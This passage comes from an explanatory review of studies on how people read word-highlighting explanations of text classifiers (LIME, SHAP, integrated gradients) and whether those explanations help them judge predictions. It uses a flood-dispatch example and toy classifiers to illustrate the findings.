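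Bars seem a better choice than corrected shading. A corrected shade no longer matches the word's score, which would confuse anyone who compared the colours with the numbers. The correction is also based on ratings from one group of crowd-workers reading short reviews, so it may not suit dispatchers reading emergency messages.

### The words next to it

*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) used the same rating task with 150 sentences from Wikipedia and a supposed fact-checking system. One experiment used random scores and analysed 64 people's ratings. The other used SHAP scores and had 36 participants. The table shows which factors had a statistically significant effect with plain colours in these two experiments and in the three by Schuff and colleagues.

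| Factor | Reviews, random | German, random | Reviews, integrated gradients | Wikipedia, random | Wikipedia, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Sentences already seen | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Rank of the shade in its sentence | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Capital letters | no | yes | no | yes | no |
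| Grammatical role | no | yes | no | yes | yes |

Word length was the only factor that had an effect every time. Jacovi and colleagues write that they reproduced the effect of capital letters with both kinds of scores, but they report a p-value of 0.71 for it with SHAP, which is no evidence of an effect.

They mainly wanted to know whether the colour of one word changes how people read the next. In "New York", for example, a deep shade on "New" might make "York" seem more important. They counted two adjacent words as a phrase if the words formed a grammatical unit and often occurred together, as in "ice hockey".

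With random scores, the direction of the effect of a neighbouring word's colour depended on whether the two words formed a phrase. If they didn't, a deeply coloured neighbour on either side made the rated word seem less important, as a grey square looks lighter next to a black one. If they did, a deeply coloured word on the left made the rated word seem more important, but only if the rated word had a medium shade. When the other word in the phrase was on the right, its colour had no detectable effect.

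In the SHAP experiment, by contrast, only a phrase partner on the right had a significant effect. It raised the apparent importance of pale words but lowered that of words with a medium shade. Jacovi and colleagues suspect the results differ because neighbouring SHAP scores are related to each other, whereas random scores are not. With only 36 participants, the difference may also be partly due to chance. Across the experiments, neighbouring words could affect how important a word seemed, and the effect depended on whether the words formed a phrase, but a designer couldn't use these results to predict the effect in a given sentence.

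The effect is also small compared with that of the word's own shade. Jacovi and colleagues plot it without giving its size in rating points, but their test statistics allow a rough comparison. The F statistic, which is larger when a factor accounts for more of the variation in the ratings, was 581 for the word's own shade and at most 1.5 for a neighbour's. A neighbouring word's shade is unlikely to make a dispatcher mistake a pale word for a dark one, but it might make them misjudge which of two similar shades is darker.

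Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations should keep scoring single words. Their doubt has some support, since people don't seem to read "New" and "York" as separate pieces of evidence even when the screen colours them separately.

### The reasons readers supply

Colours show which words had an influence but not why, so readers have to supply the reasons themselves. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) propose that people start by expecting an AI system to decide as they would, then compare its explanation with the one they would have given. The theory's predictions matched people's guesses about an image classifier, but the study did not test coloured text. The theory would fit the participant who gave the red full stop a low rating.

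People are also used to reading text that others have highlighted. A student may highlight a textbook to summarise it, and a lawyer may highlight a contract to support a claim. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* argues that readers interpret a classifier's highlights in the same two ways. Someone who takes the highlights as a summary will assume the classifier first picked out the important words and then decided from those words alone. Someone who takes them as evidence will assume it decided first and then marked words that support the decision.

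Reading the highlighted words as a summary is wrong for LIME and Captum, because the classifier processes the whole message and the software computes the scores afterwards. Reading them as evidence is closer, but people who do so usually also believe that the highlighted words alone would be enough for the decision, which neither tool checks by default.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose checking whether the selected words alone produce the same prediction. After the classifier predicts from the full text, the software selects some words and runs the classifier on only those. It shows the words only if the prediction stays the same. For "not good", the word "not" would pass because the toy classifier gives it a 0.3 probability of being positive and so still predicts "negative". "Good" would fail because its probability is 0.9. The classifier also trains on texts with some words hidden, so that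 the shortened texts are more like its training data.

A highlight that passes this check can still mislead readers who take it for a complete account. The procedure guarantees that the marked words support the prediction, but the classifier may have used other words too.

### Four conclusions about "not good"

Readers seem most likely to over-interpret explanations they find easy to understand. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people explanations of two simple models that didn't use text, then asked them about facts each explanation conveyed and claims it left open. Feature importance, the kind of explanation closest to word scores, was among the easiest to understand and among the most often over-interpreted. People who over-interpreted an explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits.

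A second toy classifier gives the same answer as the first for "not good" but different answers for each word alone. Comparing the two helps show which conclusions go too far.

| Text | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| not good | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| good | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| not | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| (empty text) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The second classifier subtracts 0.45 for "not" and adds 0.15 for "good", whatever the other word is. It treats "not" as a negative word in its own right and does not model negation. Yet LIME with equal weights, Shapley values, and integrated gradients with the simple interpolation used earlier all give both classifiers the same scores, −0.45 for "not" and +0.15 for "good", so the coloured words would look identical.

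A reader may first conclude that "not" caused the negative answer. This is true of both classifiers here, in the sense that they would have answered "positive" without "not". A leave-one-out score shown next to the original probability supports the conclusion, because subtracting the score from that probability gives the probability without the word (0.2 − (−0.7) = 0.9). A high LIME score doesn't support it in general, because LIME also gives weight to redundant words, such as "trapped" when "attic" alone would be enough for "rescue".

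*EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for end users, reports that some participants assumed that feature scores were causal, or that the features acted independently. It advises designers to warn users that changing an important feature may not change the outcome in the real world. Its evidence comes from tables and images, but people could make the same mistake with messages. For example, deleting "trapped" from the message about the neighbour in the attic may change the classifier's answer, but it doesn't change the neighbour's situation.

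The second conclusion is that removing a marked word would change the result. A reader who sees +0.15 for "good" will expect the probability of "positive" to fall if the word is removed. It falls from 0.2 to 0.05 with the second classifier but rises from 0.2 to 0.3 with the first. The predicted label stays "negative" with both. Only the leave-one-out scores, −0.1 for the first classifier and +0.15 for the second, support a claim about removal. They don't support a claim about replacement, since neither table shows the effect of changing "good" to "bad".

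Third, a reader may assume that unmarked words didn't matter, because highlights attract the eye. *Eye Tracking on Text Reading with Visual Enhancements* (2024) cites an earlier experiment in which about half of readers' fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot, fell on highlighted areas. Suppose the screen has room for one word and marks only "not". The unmarked word "good" still matters because it changes the effect of "not", even though deleting "good" alone changes the first classifier's probability by just 0.1. With "good" in the text, deleting "not" raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9 and reverses the answer. Without "good", deleting "not" raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.5, and the answer is still "negative" under the usual rule.

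The sufficiency measure deletes all the unmarked words together. It can support a claim that those words made no difference, but only when the marked words are present.

Lastly, readers may believe that the classifier understood a word as they do. Anyone who sees "not" in a deep colour will probably assume that the classifier used it to reverse "good". Only the first classifier does this, but none of the three methods can distinguish it from the second. The outputs for the shorter texts show the difference, because "good" on its own adds 0.4 in the first classifier but only 0.15 in the second. In practice, it would be simpler to try a new text, such as "not bad".

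In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) argue that a word score identifies something in the text that influenced the system, but not how the system represented that word or which alternative would have led to a different result, so readers fill in both themselves. For example, a classifier labels the review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and the explanation marks a phrase that includes "Mexican". One reader may think the country mattered and expect a different result for "Indian", while another may think the type of food mattered and expect a different result for "fish". They recommend letting readers test such guesses by changing the text and running the system again.

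### Which displays people like

People may not like a display that they read accurately. Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, asked five medical experts to sort 200 research articles each by type, such as systematic reviews and randomised trials. A classifier that was right about 97% of the time suggested a type, and the screen marked words in the abstract with background colour, darker text or a bar under each word. In a control condition, the abstract had no marks.

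The marks showed attention weights, which are numbers a transformer uses to combine information from different tokens. Researchers disagree about whether these weights explain a prediction, and they are not the scores LIME or integrated gradients would give. Low ratings could therefore mean that the display was poor, that the weights marked unhelpful words, or both.

The experts rated the marked words for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. Bars scored lowest for every type of article. For systematic reviews, they averaged 1.75, compared with 2.58 for background colour. For randomised trials, they averaged 1.62, compared with 2.34 for darker text. The classifier's predicted probability averaged above 4 for every type of article, however the words were marked.

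The experts also filled in a standard questionnaire about workload, on which lower scores are better.

| Display | Mental demand | Effort | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 46.1 | 49.7 | 27.8 |
| Background colour | 37.2 | 42.4 | 30.3 |
| Darker text | 49.1 | 54.3 | 43.3 |
| Bars | 48.5 | 56.5 | 49.4 |

Background colour was the least demanding, but the experts were slightly less frustrated with no marks, perhaps because they already knew the website that way. The thousand ratings are also limited evidence, because they reflect the tastes of only five people.

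Bars were the least popular display in the study by Carvallo and colleagues, although they removed the effect of word length in the experiment by Schuff and colleagues. The two studies used different kinds of bar. Carvallo and colleagues put theirs directly under the words of a whole abstract, which probably made the text harder to read. A bar chart of the top few words, like LIME's, might be more acceptable, but neither study tested one.

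Ordinary readers may prefer another kind of explanation to coloured words. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, asked 166 people to compare two explanations of why a system had judged a product review to be fake or genuine. One coloured the words using layer-wise relevance propagation. The other was a short list of reasons, which a large language model wrote using a template based on interviews about how people spot fake reviews.

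Participants compared the explanations on a scale from −2 (much better with coloured words) to +2 (much better with written reasons). The average was 1.31 for how understandable they were, 1.22 for trust and 0.83 for mental effort. The answers about understanding, satisfaction, trust and help with the decision were so closely correlated that they probably measure one overall preference. In their comments, people said that the highlighting was hard to follow and that they couldn't see what connected the marked words. Some asked for fewer highlights, or for a short note next to each one explaining why it mattered. A few liked the highlighting because it was quick to read.

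Highlighting words is difficult to use for explaining fake reviews, because fake and genuine reviews use much the same vocabulary. Naveed and colleagues expect highlighting to work better in tasks such as sentiment analysis, where single words are often revealing.

The study also didn't test whether the written reasons matched what the classifier had used. In the published example, one reason for calling a review fake is its awkward punctuation, but the coloured version has no punctuation. If the classifier received the review in that form, it can't have used the punctuation, and readers preferred an explanation that was partly untrue. Many participants took the explanations to be about both the review and the system's reasoning, so they could easily mistake a good argument that the review was fake for an account of how the system had classified it.

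## Whether highlights help people judge a prediction

A dispatcher who reads the colours correctly might need to use them to choose the better of two classifiers, predict what a classifier will do with a new text, notice a wrong answer, or make better decisions with the classifier than either would make alone. Highlights work best for exposing a bad classifier, but dispatchers spend most of their time on single messages, where they need to notice wrong answers.

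### Choosing the better classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues ran the best-known test in 2016, using the newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism. They trained one classifier on the original posts, which included giveaway words such as "Posting", and another on the same posts after removing many of those words by hand. To see how well each worked outside the newsgroups, they collected 819 web pages on each subject and ran both classifiers on them.

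| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who chose by the usual test accuracy would pick the original classifier, which is only slightly more accurate than random guessing on the web pages.

The participants were crowd-workers who knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. They saw both classifiers' explanations of six posts side by side, with up to six words per explanation, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. A hundred people took part in each of four conditions. The explanations came either from LIME or from a simpler method that removes the most influential words one at a time. The six posts were chosen either at random or by a procedure called submodular pick.

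Submodular pick tries to show the reader as many of the influential words as possible in a few texts. It first gives each word an importance,

importance of word j = √(Σᵢ |wᵢⱼ|)

where wᵢⱼ is the word's score in text i. It then picks the text whose explanation contains the most important words in total. After that, it keeps adding the text that contributes the most importance from words the reader hasn't seen yet. If the first post already shows "Posting" and "Host", a second post with the same two words adds nothing.

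People were good at picking the cleaned classifier in all four conditions, and did best with LIME and submodular pick. Every condition showed explanations, so we can't tell from the experiment how people would have done with only the posts and predictions. They would probably have done little better than chance, since both classifiers label most newsgroup posts correctly.

In 2019, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni set a similar task and got a much less encouraging result. For both Amazon product reviews and abstracts of scientific articles, they trained a good neural network and a weaker one that scored about 0.09 lower on F1, a common measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. Participants saw one text at a time, with the top three words or phrases for each network highlighted, and chose the more reasonable network. A confident correct choice earned the explanation method 1 point and a hesitant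 one 0.5. Wrong choices lost it the same amounts, and "no preference" counted as 0.

LIME averaged −0.02 on the reviews and 0.03 on the abstracts, about what guessing would give. Randomly chosen words scored 0.02 and −0.11, respectively. The best of the nine methods reached only 0.07 on the reviews and 0.12 on the abstracts. Three people answered each question about the reviews, and their answers agreed barely more than chance would predict.

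The results may differ partly because these participants judged from one text instead of six. The classifiers also had different faults. The bad newsgroup classifier used obviously irrelevant words. The weaker review network had trained for one pass through the data instead of eight, so it probably used many of the same words as the better network, but less well. A highlighted "great" looks equally reasonable from either network.

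People also judged the explanations by things that had little to do with the networks. When two explanations made about equal sense, people preferred the one with more highlighted text. Some marked down phrases that ran awkwardly from the end of one sentence into the next.

### Striking out words

Ribeiro and colleagues also asked crowd-workers to repair the original newsgroup classifier. Ten people each saw ten posts, with ten explanation words per post, and marked words that the classifier should not use. The researchers retrained the classifier once for each person, without the words that person had marked. Five new people then worked on each of the ten new classifiers, and five more on each of the resulting 50, which produced 250 classifiers.

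A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so a chain of three people needed less than 11 minutes to produce a final classifier. Accuracy on the web pages improved even though none of the participants knew the pages existed. It improved more when submodular pick chose the posts than when they were chosen at random. People removed 200 words on average with submodular pick, compared with 157 with random posts.

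This is probably the strongest evidence that LIME can help non-experts, because the experiment measured accuracy on new material rather than people's opinions. However, it didn't compare LIME with a plain list of common words. "Posting" was common in the training examples, so people might have struck it out just as readily from such a list. The experiment shows that people can recognise irrelevant words, but not that they need LIME to find them.

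In a third experiment, which used pictures, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the background. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. After the students saw explanations, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as something it might be using rose from 12 to 25. The students weren't non-experts, and answering the same questions twice may have prompted some of them to think again, but the change is large and in the right direction.

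Dispatchers could do a similar job before the town starts using its flood classifier. If they saw that "Sent" and "iPhone" counted towards "information only", they would know at once that something was wrong, and a developer could fix it.

### Predicting what the classifier will do

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its answers. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) used this idea to test five explanation methods, including LIME, with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students worked either with sentences from film reviews or with records of people's circumstances, which a classifier used to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year.

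In one test, students studied 16 examples with the classifier's answers and then predicted its answers for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated their predictions. In the other test, they saw an input, the classifier's answer and an altered version of the input. They predicted the classifier's answer for the altered version, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one. The classifier was right on half of the inputs, so students couldn't do well just by judging the reviews for themselves.

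With LIME, accuracy rose by 11.3 percentage points on the income records but by only 1.0 point on the film reviews, where students averaged 63% before seeing explanations. The margin of error for the reviews was nearly 10 points either way, so the study is too small to rule out a moderate benefit or harm. None of the other methods clearly helped with the reviews overall. Everyone first made predictions without explanations, so practice may account for part of any gain.

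The income records probably suit LIME better than the reviews do because every record has the same few columns. A student who learns that one column matters can use that when judging the next record, while an important word in one review may not appear in the next.

A list of word weights can be little help in predicting how a classifier will label an edited text. In one example, the classifier labelled the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but changed its answer to negative when "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" were replaced with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid". LIME's explanation of the original gave each of the three replaced words a weight below 0.04, against a starting value of 0.91, so a student who read those numbers correctly would have expected the answer to stay positive.

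Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, gave people a much better chance to learn. Their classifiers sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake. People are right about 60% of the time on this task, and the study's BERT classifier was right 90% of the time. The 173 crowd-workers spent an hour and a half on the study. For each of 20 training reviews, they guessed the classifier's answer and then edited the review to make the classifier less sure, watching its confidence and the highlights change as they typed. They could change "My husband and I" to "We", but they couldn't change what the guest had experienced. A test review without highlights followed every two training reviews.

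The table shows the results for BERT. The last two columns give the average fall in the classifier's confidence, in percentage points.

| Help during training | Classifier's answers guessed correctly | Fall in confidence, training | Fall in confidence, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 57.1% | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4% | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| Highlights from a linear imitation of BERT | 60.5% | 22.6 | 14.9 |
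| The same, plus a list of 40 words | 55.7% | 29.9 | 23.6 |

None of the other groups guessed the classifier's answers significantly better than the group without highlights. Integrated gradients helped people change the classifier's confidence, but only while they could see the highlights. LIME didn't help even while its highlights were visible. People did pay attention to them, since two-thirds of the first words they replaced were among the most strongly highlighted fifth.

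The most useful help was a global explanation, which describes how the classifier treats reviews in general rather than explaining one prediction. Arora and colleagues trained a simple linear model to copy BERT's answers on thousands of other hotel reviews, and it agreed with BERT 88% of the time. They coloured each review by that model's weights and listed the 20 words it most associated with each class. People who had seen the list made the classifier change its answer on 32% of test reviews, compared with 12% for people with no help. The colours without the list also seemed to help in the test, but that improvement was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

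The list worked better because it described how the classifier generally behaves, which people could apply to the next review. With highlights on individual reviews, they had to infer that behaviour from a few examples. A dispatcher who wants to know what kinds of message the classifier tends to misfile would probably learn more from a page of typical words for each class than from a week of highlighted messages.

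The training results may matter more than the test results for a dispatcher, whose screen would always show the highlights. Integrated gradients did help during training. But the people in this study were trying to change the classifier's answer, while a dispatcher has to decide whether to accept it.

### Noticing a wrong answer

Overreliance means accepting a classifier's wrong answer, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. Useful highlights would reduce at least one of these errors without increasing the other by as much.

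Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's second task shows why it is difficult to judge a prediction from highlights. They showed people only the top three words of an explanation and asked them to guess the class of the text. The network had given every prediction a probability above 90%, but half of the predictions were wrong. LIME scored highest of the nine methods on both collections, at about 0.7 overall, while random words scored below 0.1.

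| LIME's score | Network was right | Network was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Scientific abstracts | 0.75 | 0.64 |

A positive score means people chose the same class as the network, even when the network was wrong. LIME worked as intended in those cases, since an accurate explanation of a wrong answer should show the words that support it. But three words from the explanation made the predicted class look almost as convincing when the network was wrong as when it was right.

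The third task used uncertain predictions, with a probability below 0.7. People saw the probabilities, along with three words for the predicted class and three against it, and chose the class they thought was correct. LIME scored 0.02 on the reviews and −0.02 on the abstracts, no better than random words. On the reviews, LIME scored 0.50 when the network was right and −0.45 when the network was wrong, so people mostly chose the predicted class either way. However, they couldn't see the text itself, which would make it much harder for them to overrule the network than for a dispatcher who can see the whole message.

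In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), crowd-workers read the full text of hotel reviews and judged whether they were genuine or fake. They had different amounts of help from a linear classifier that was right 87% of the time. Each version of the task had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each. The highlights marked the ten words with the largest weights in shades of blue, without showing which class each word supported.

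| What people saw with the review | Their accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Predicted label | 61.9% |
| Predicted label and highlights | 72.5% |
| Predicted label and a statement that the classifier is 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Highlights without the predicted label improved accuracy only slightly. Adding them to the label improved it by more than 10 points, which looks like a clear success. But people who saw both accepted the label 78.7% of the time. If they had chosen at random which labels to accept, they would have been right in

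0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 0.71

or 71% of cases, almost as many as the 72.5% they achieved. The highlights seem to have worked mainly by persuading people to accept more answers from a classifier that was usually right, and hardly at all by showing them which answers to accept.

When Lai and Tan highlighted words at random, people still accepted 73.4% of the labels, significantly more than with the label alone. Real highlights added another 5 points, so people did get something from the choice of words. In every version with a label, people accepted correct labels somewhat more often than wrong ones, but the difference was statistically significant in only two versions, one with the accuracy statement and one with the random highlights.

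People accepted more of the classifier's labels when told that it was 50% accurate than when told nothing about its accuracy, even though 50% is no better than guessing between two classes. Adding that it was correct "5 out of 10 times" removed this effect.

### Deciding better together

When a classifier is right 87% of the time and people are right 51% of the time, the best strategy is to accept every answer the classifier gives. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found the same problem throughout the earlier experiments they reviewed. Explanations had brought people closer to the AI system's accuracy, but the system would have done better on its own. The lead author is Gagan Bansal, not the Mohit Bansal who worked with Hase. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, who led the work on LIME, is a co-author.

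The study was designed to pair people with a classifier of similar ability, so that each might correct the other's mistakes. Crowd-workers decided whether reviews were positive or negative, using 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews chosen so that a RoBERTa classifier was right 84% of the time. About 100 people took part in each condition, with extra pay for scoring above 90%, which nobody could reach by simply copying the classifier. Every group that got help saw the classifier's answer and its confidence, and some also saw LIME's highlights.

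| Who decided | Accuracy on beer reviews |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| Classifier alone | 84% |
| People who saw the answer and confidence | 89% |
| People who also saw LIME's highlights for that answer | 88% |

People and the classifier did better together than either did alone, but showing highlights with the confidence figure helped no more than showing the figure alone. On the book reviews, too, people with highlights did not differ significantly from people without them. In a third experiment, written explanations didn't improve answers to law school admission questions either.

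On the beer reviews, highlights made people more accurate when the classifier was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This difference matters more to a dispatcher than the averages, which hide it. As an invented example of how the two effects can cancel out, suppose the flood classifier labels 84 of 100 messages correctly, and a dispatcher who rejects a wrong label always chooses the right one.

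| | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without highlights | 76 of 84 | 8 of 16 | 84 |
| With highlights | 80 of 84 | 4 of 16 | 84 |

Overall accuracy is the same, but the dispatcher with highlights misses four more of the classifier's mistakes and wrongly rejects four fewer correct labels. If the missed mistakes are rescue messages filed under "information only", the highlights do more harm than good.

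When the classifier was wrong about a book review, people who saw highlights for its answer were about 5 points more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. This is an exception to Bansal and colleagues' summary of their study, which says that explanations increased acceptance whether or not the system was correct. They suggest that most people could easily see the classifier's mistakes on book reviews and so became wary of it. Participants' own accounts support this: 30% of those reading book reviews said they mostly ignored the classifier, compared with 23% for beer reviews. People shown highlights can therefore still be suitably wary of a classifier, at least when they have seen it fail and learned of it straight away. Participants in this experiment got that feedback after every review, but a dispatcher may not learn for hours, if ever, that a message was in the wrong place.

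Bansal and colleagues tried several ways to make highlights less persuasive. One display highlighted words supporting each class in different colours. Another did this only when the classifier was less confident than usual, and otherwise highlighted only the words supporting its answer. The second display made people agree less often with the less confident answers, but their final accuracy didn't improve, perhaps because doubting an answer is easier than finding a better one. For another group, one of the researchers chose convincing phrases by hand. That didn't significantly improve accuracy either, so LIME's poor choice of words is unlikely to be the main problem.

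Among people who mentioned the explanations in their comments, 27% of beer review readers and 32% of book review readers said the highlights helped them read faster. That would help a dispatcher with 2,000 messages, but it could also lead them to accept a wrong prediction. For example, one book review begins with praise but ends negatively. The classifier wrongly labeled it positive, and a reader who stopped at the highlighted opening would have agreed.

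*Engaging with AI* (2025), a study of decision support without word highlights, also supports showing confidence. Doing so significantly changed how people relied on the system, while written and visual explanations made little difference. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) studied highlights and written explanations for judging tutors' feedback. It reports that teams of people and AI often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone.

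The best defence of highlights is that the participants in these studies may not represent the people who would use them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, finds that most studies recruit crowd-workers. A crowd-worker reading about beer has no information that the classifier lacks. An experienced dispatcher knows which streets flood first and what frightened people tend to leave out, and might see a fault in a highlight that a crowd-worker would miss. Bansal and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to experts in high-stakes work. But experts could also be overconfident in their reading of the colours, so researchers should test the doctors and moderators that developers build these displays for, rather than assume that they will do better.

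### Absurd words and sensible words

Highlights helped people reject the newsgroup classifier but not the wrong answers about beer, mostly because the newsgroup classifier's mistake was visible in the highlighted words themselves. People only had to notice that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. A classifier that misjudges a beer review usually relies on words that really are about liking or disliking beer, but weighs them wrongly against the rest of the review. Highlighting a few words doesn't show what the right balance would have been.

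Suppose the flood classifier labels 840 of 1,000 messages correctly, and the highlighted words look sensible for 95% of the correct labels and 85% of the wrong ones.

| Highlighted words | Label correct | Label wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 798 | 136 | 85% |
| Absurd | 42 | 24 | 64% |

Before looking at the highlights, the dispatcher should expect a label to be right 84% of the time. Sensible highlighted words should raise that to only 85%. Absurd ones should lower it to 64%, which is a useful warning, but they appear on just 66 messages, and 136 of the 160 mistakes are in other messages. If the dispatcher treats sensible words as proof and stops checking those messages, they will overlook most of the classifier's errors.

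Confidence did better than this in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. They divided the 50 predictions in each of the two sets of reviews into a more confident half and a less confident half. In both sets, the classifier made one mistake in the more confident half (96% right) and seven in the other (72% right). The researchers had first adjusted the confidence figures to match how often the classifier was right, because neural networks' unadjusted figures are often too high, which makes them less helpful.

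Confidence figures don't reveal a fault that makes the classifier confidently wrong. The newsgroup classifier might have been very sure about any post that contained "Posting". Highlights could therefore be useful before the town uses the classifier, when people who know about floods can look through them for absurd words. Once the classifier is in use, adjusted confidence figures are probably a better guide to which messages need a second look.

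Absurd highlights are also better evidence about the classifier than about a single answer. In the invented example, 64% of the labels with absurd highlights are still correct. A dispatcher who sees "iPhone" highlighted should report it, but shouldn't assume that the message is in the wrong place.

### Whether ratings measure anything useful

Asking people whether an explanation helped is much easier than measuring whether it did, and Hase and Bansal did both. They asked students to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME's explanations of film reviews averaged 4.78, the highest of the five methods, but raised students' accuracy by only 1 point. Evidently, people can feel that they have seen the reasons for an answer without being able to use them.

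Hase and Bansal also found no link between ratings and accuracy for individual explanations. For film reviews, they estimated that a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. A small link is still possible, but too weak to use for choosing between methods.

The experiments on beer and book reviews gave a similar result. On beer reviews, 70% of people who saw the hand-picked highlights found the classifier's help useful, compared with 57% of people who saw only its confidence. On book reviews, the figures were 65% and 49%. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups, so a company can't rely on a satisfaction survey to tell whether its highlights help people judge predictions.

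When Lai and Tan asked participants to estimate their own scores, about 42% chose the right range, 40% guessed too low and 18% guessed too high, so people don't always overestimate how well they are doing. It is more likely that they misjudge the value of the help than their own ability.

In *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024) compared three kinds of rating on film reviews, and each gave a different result. The 42 participants saw explanations from LIME and from Anchors, which picks out a few words that are enough to secure the prediction. They also saw explanations from a logistic regression and a decision tree, two simple models that describe the classifier as a whole.

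| Explanation | Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | People who trusted it most |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3.04 | 27 |
| Decision tree | 2.96 | 9 |
| Anchors | 2.62 | 1 |
| LIME | 2.55 | 2 |

Anchors scored near the bottom on both measures. Yet Cesarini and colleagues called it the most useful of the four because it most reduced the time people took to classify a review. A different kind of explanation does best on each measure, and none of the measures tests whether people made better decisions. People may answer faster only because they copy the hint.

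The participants' comments help to explain the trust ratings. People preferred words that seemed to belong in a film review, and the two models of the whole classifier were better at supplying them. Because people favoured plausible words, an explanation that exposed a faulty classifier would probably have scored badly.

Cesarini and colleagues chose not to measure reliance, arguing that text classifiers are usually accurate and people already consider them reliable. Those seem like reasons to measure it. The classifier they explained was right 86% of the time, so about one answer in seven was wrong, and people need to recognize when not to rely on it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends measuring people's performance and how well they recover from the system's errors, as well as their confidence and trust.

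For the flooded town, that would mean giving dispatchers old messages whose correct class is known. Half would see the label and its confidence, and the other half would also see highlights. The town could then count how many right labels and how many wrong labels each group accepted. The classifier usually gets 16 in every 100 messages wrong, which is too few for a short test to show a difference, so the test should include extra mistakes. The dispatchers shouldn't be told how many, but they should know that mistakes are more common than in ordinary work, or they may return to that work with the wrong level of suspicion.

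## Sentences, phrases and word pairs instead of coloured words

People in the fake-review study compared coloured words with a short list of written reasons and generally preferred the reasons. Some asked for a note beside each coloured word saying why it mattered. Software can write such notes, score phrases or pairs of words, or show a slightly changed text that gets a different label. A dispatcher can learn things from these methods that single-word colours can't show, but the methods also introduce errors of their own.

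### Putting scores into sentences

The safest way to put scores into words is a template, a fixed sentence with gaps. With "positive" as the target class, LIME with equal weights gave "not" a score of −0.45 and "good" a score of +0.15. A template might turn these scores into "The word 'not' counted most, and it counted against 'positive'. The word 'good' counted slightly in favour."

*Saliency Map Verbalization* (Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues, 2022) presents templates for longer texts. The software looks for groups of nearby words with a high average score, joins neighbouring words into phrases and inserts the best ones into a prewritten sentence template. To measure how much of the explanation the sentence covers, the paper adds up the scores of the words mentioned, ignoring signs, and divides by the total for all words. A sentence that mentioned only "not" would cover 0.45/0.60, or 75%.

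A language model can write a more natural sentence than the template, such as "This review is negative because 'not' reverses the praise in 'good'." *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) distinguishes descriptions, which list the contributions as the template does, from narratives, which connect them to explain why the model made its prediction. The language model's sentence is a narrative and contains several claims.

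| Claim | Do the scores support it? |
|---|---|
| "Not" mattered most | Yes, −0.45 is further from zero than +0.15 |
| "Not" counted against "positive" | Yes, its score is negative |
| "Good" is praise | Roughly, its score is positive |
| "Not" reverses "good" | No score covers this |

Readers will probably remember the last claim best. It is true of the first toy classifier but false of the second, which subtracts 0.45 for "not" regardless of the other word. Both classifiers get the same scores, so a language model that receives only the text and the scores cannot tell them apart. The reason it gives comes from general knowledge of English. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) warns that fluent accounts can lose their connection to the evidence and present attribution as cause.

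Developers often try to prevent this with instructions. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a tool for comparing explanation methods, has a language model put existing scores into words instead of producing its own explanation. Its example is a misclassified review, "A masterpiece of how not to make a movie". Even a perfect account of the word scores couldn't show how the classifier combined "how not to" with "masterpiece". Zia and Malik's package prompts a language model to explain the scores in the reader's own language, such as Urdu, without adding or re-ranking words. Zia and Malik have not yet tested the results.

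### What language models get wrong

Feldhus and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the text with each word's integrated gradients score for a BERT classifier in brackets after it. In one account, GPT-3.5 changed a film review's "good premise" to "bad premise". More often, it confused negative scores with negative sentiment. It interpreted negative scores correctly in only 72.5% of its accounts of film reviews, but in all its accounts of news articles, where no class is called "negative". Developers could probably avoid some of this confusion by replacing the minus sign with "counted against".

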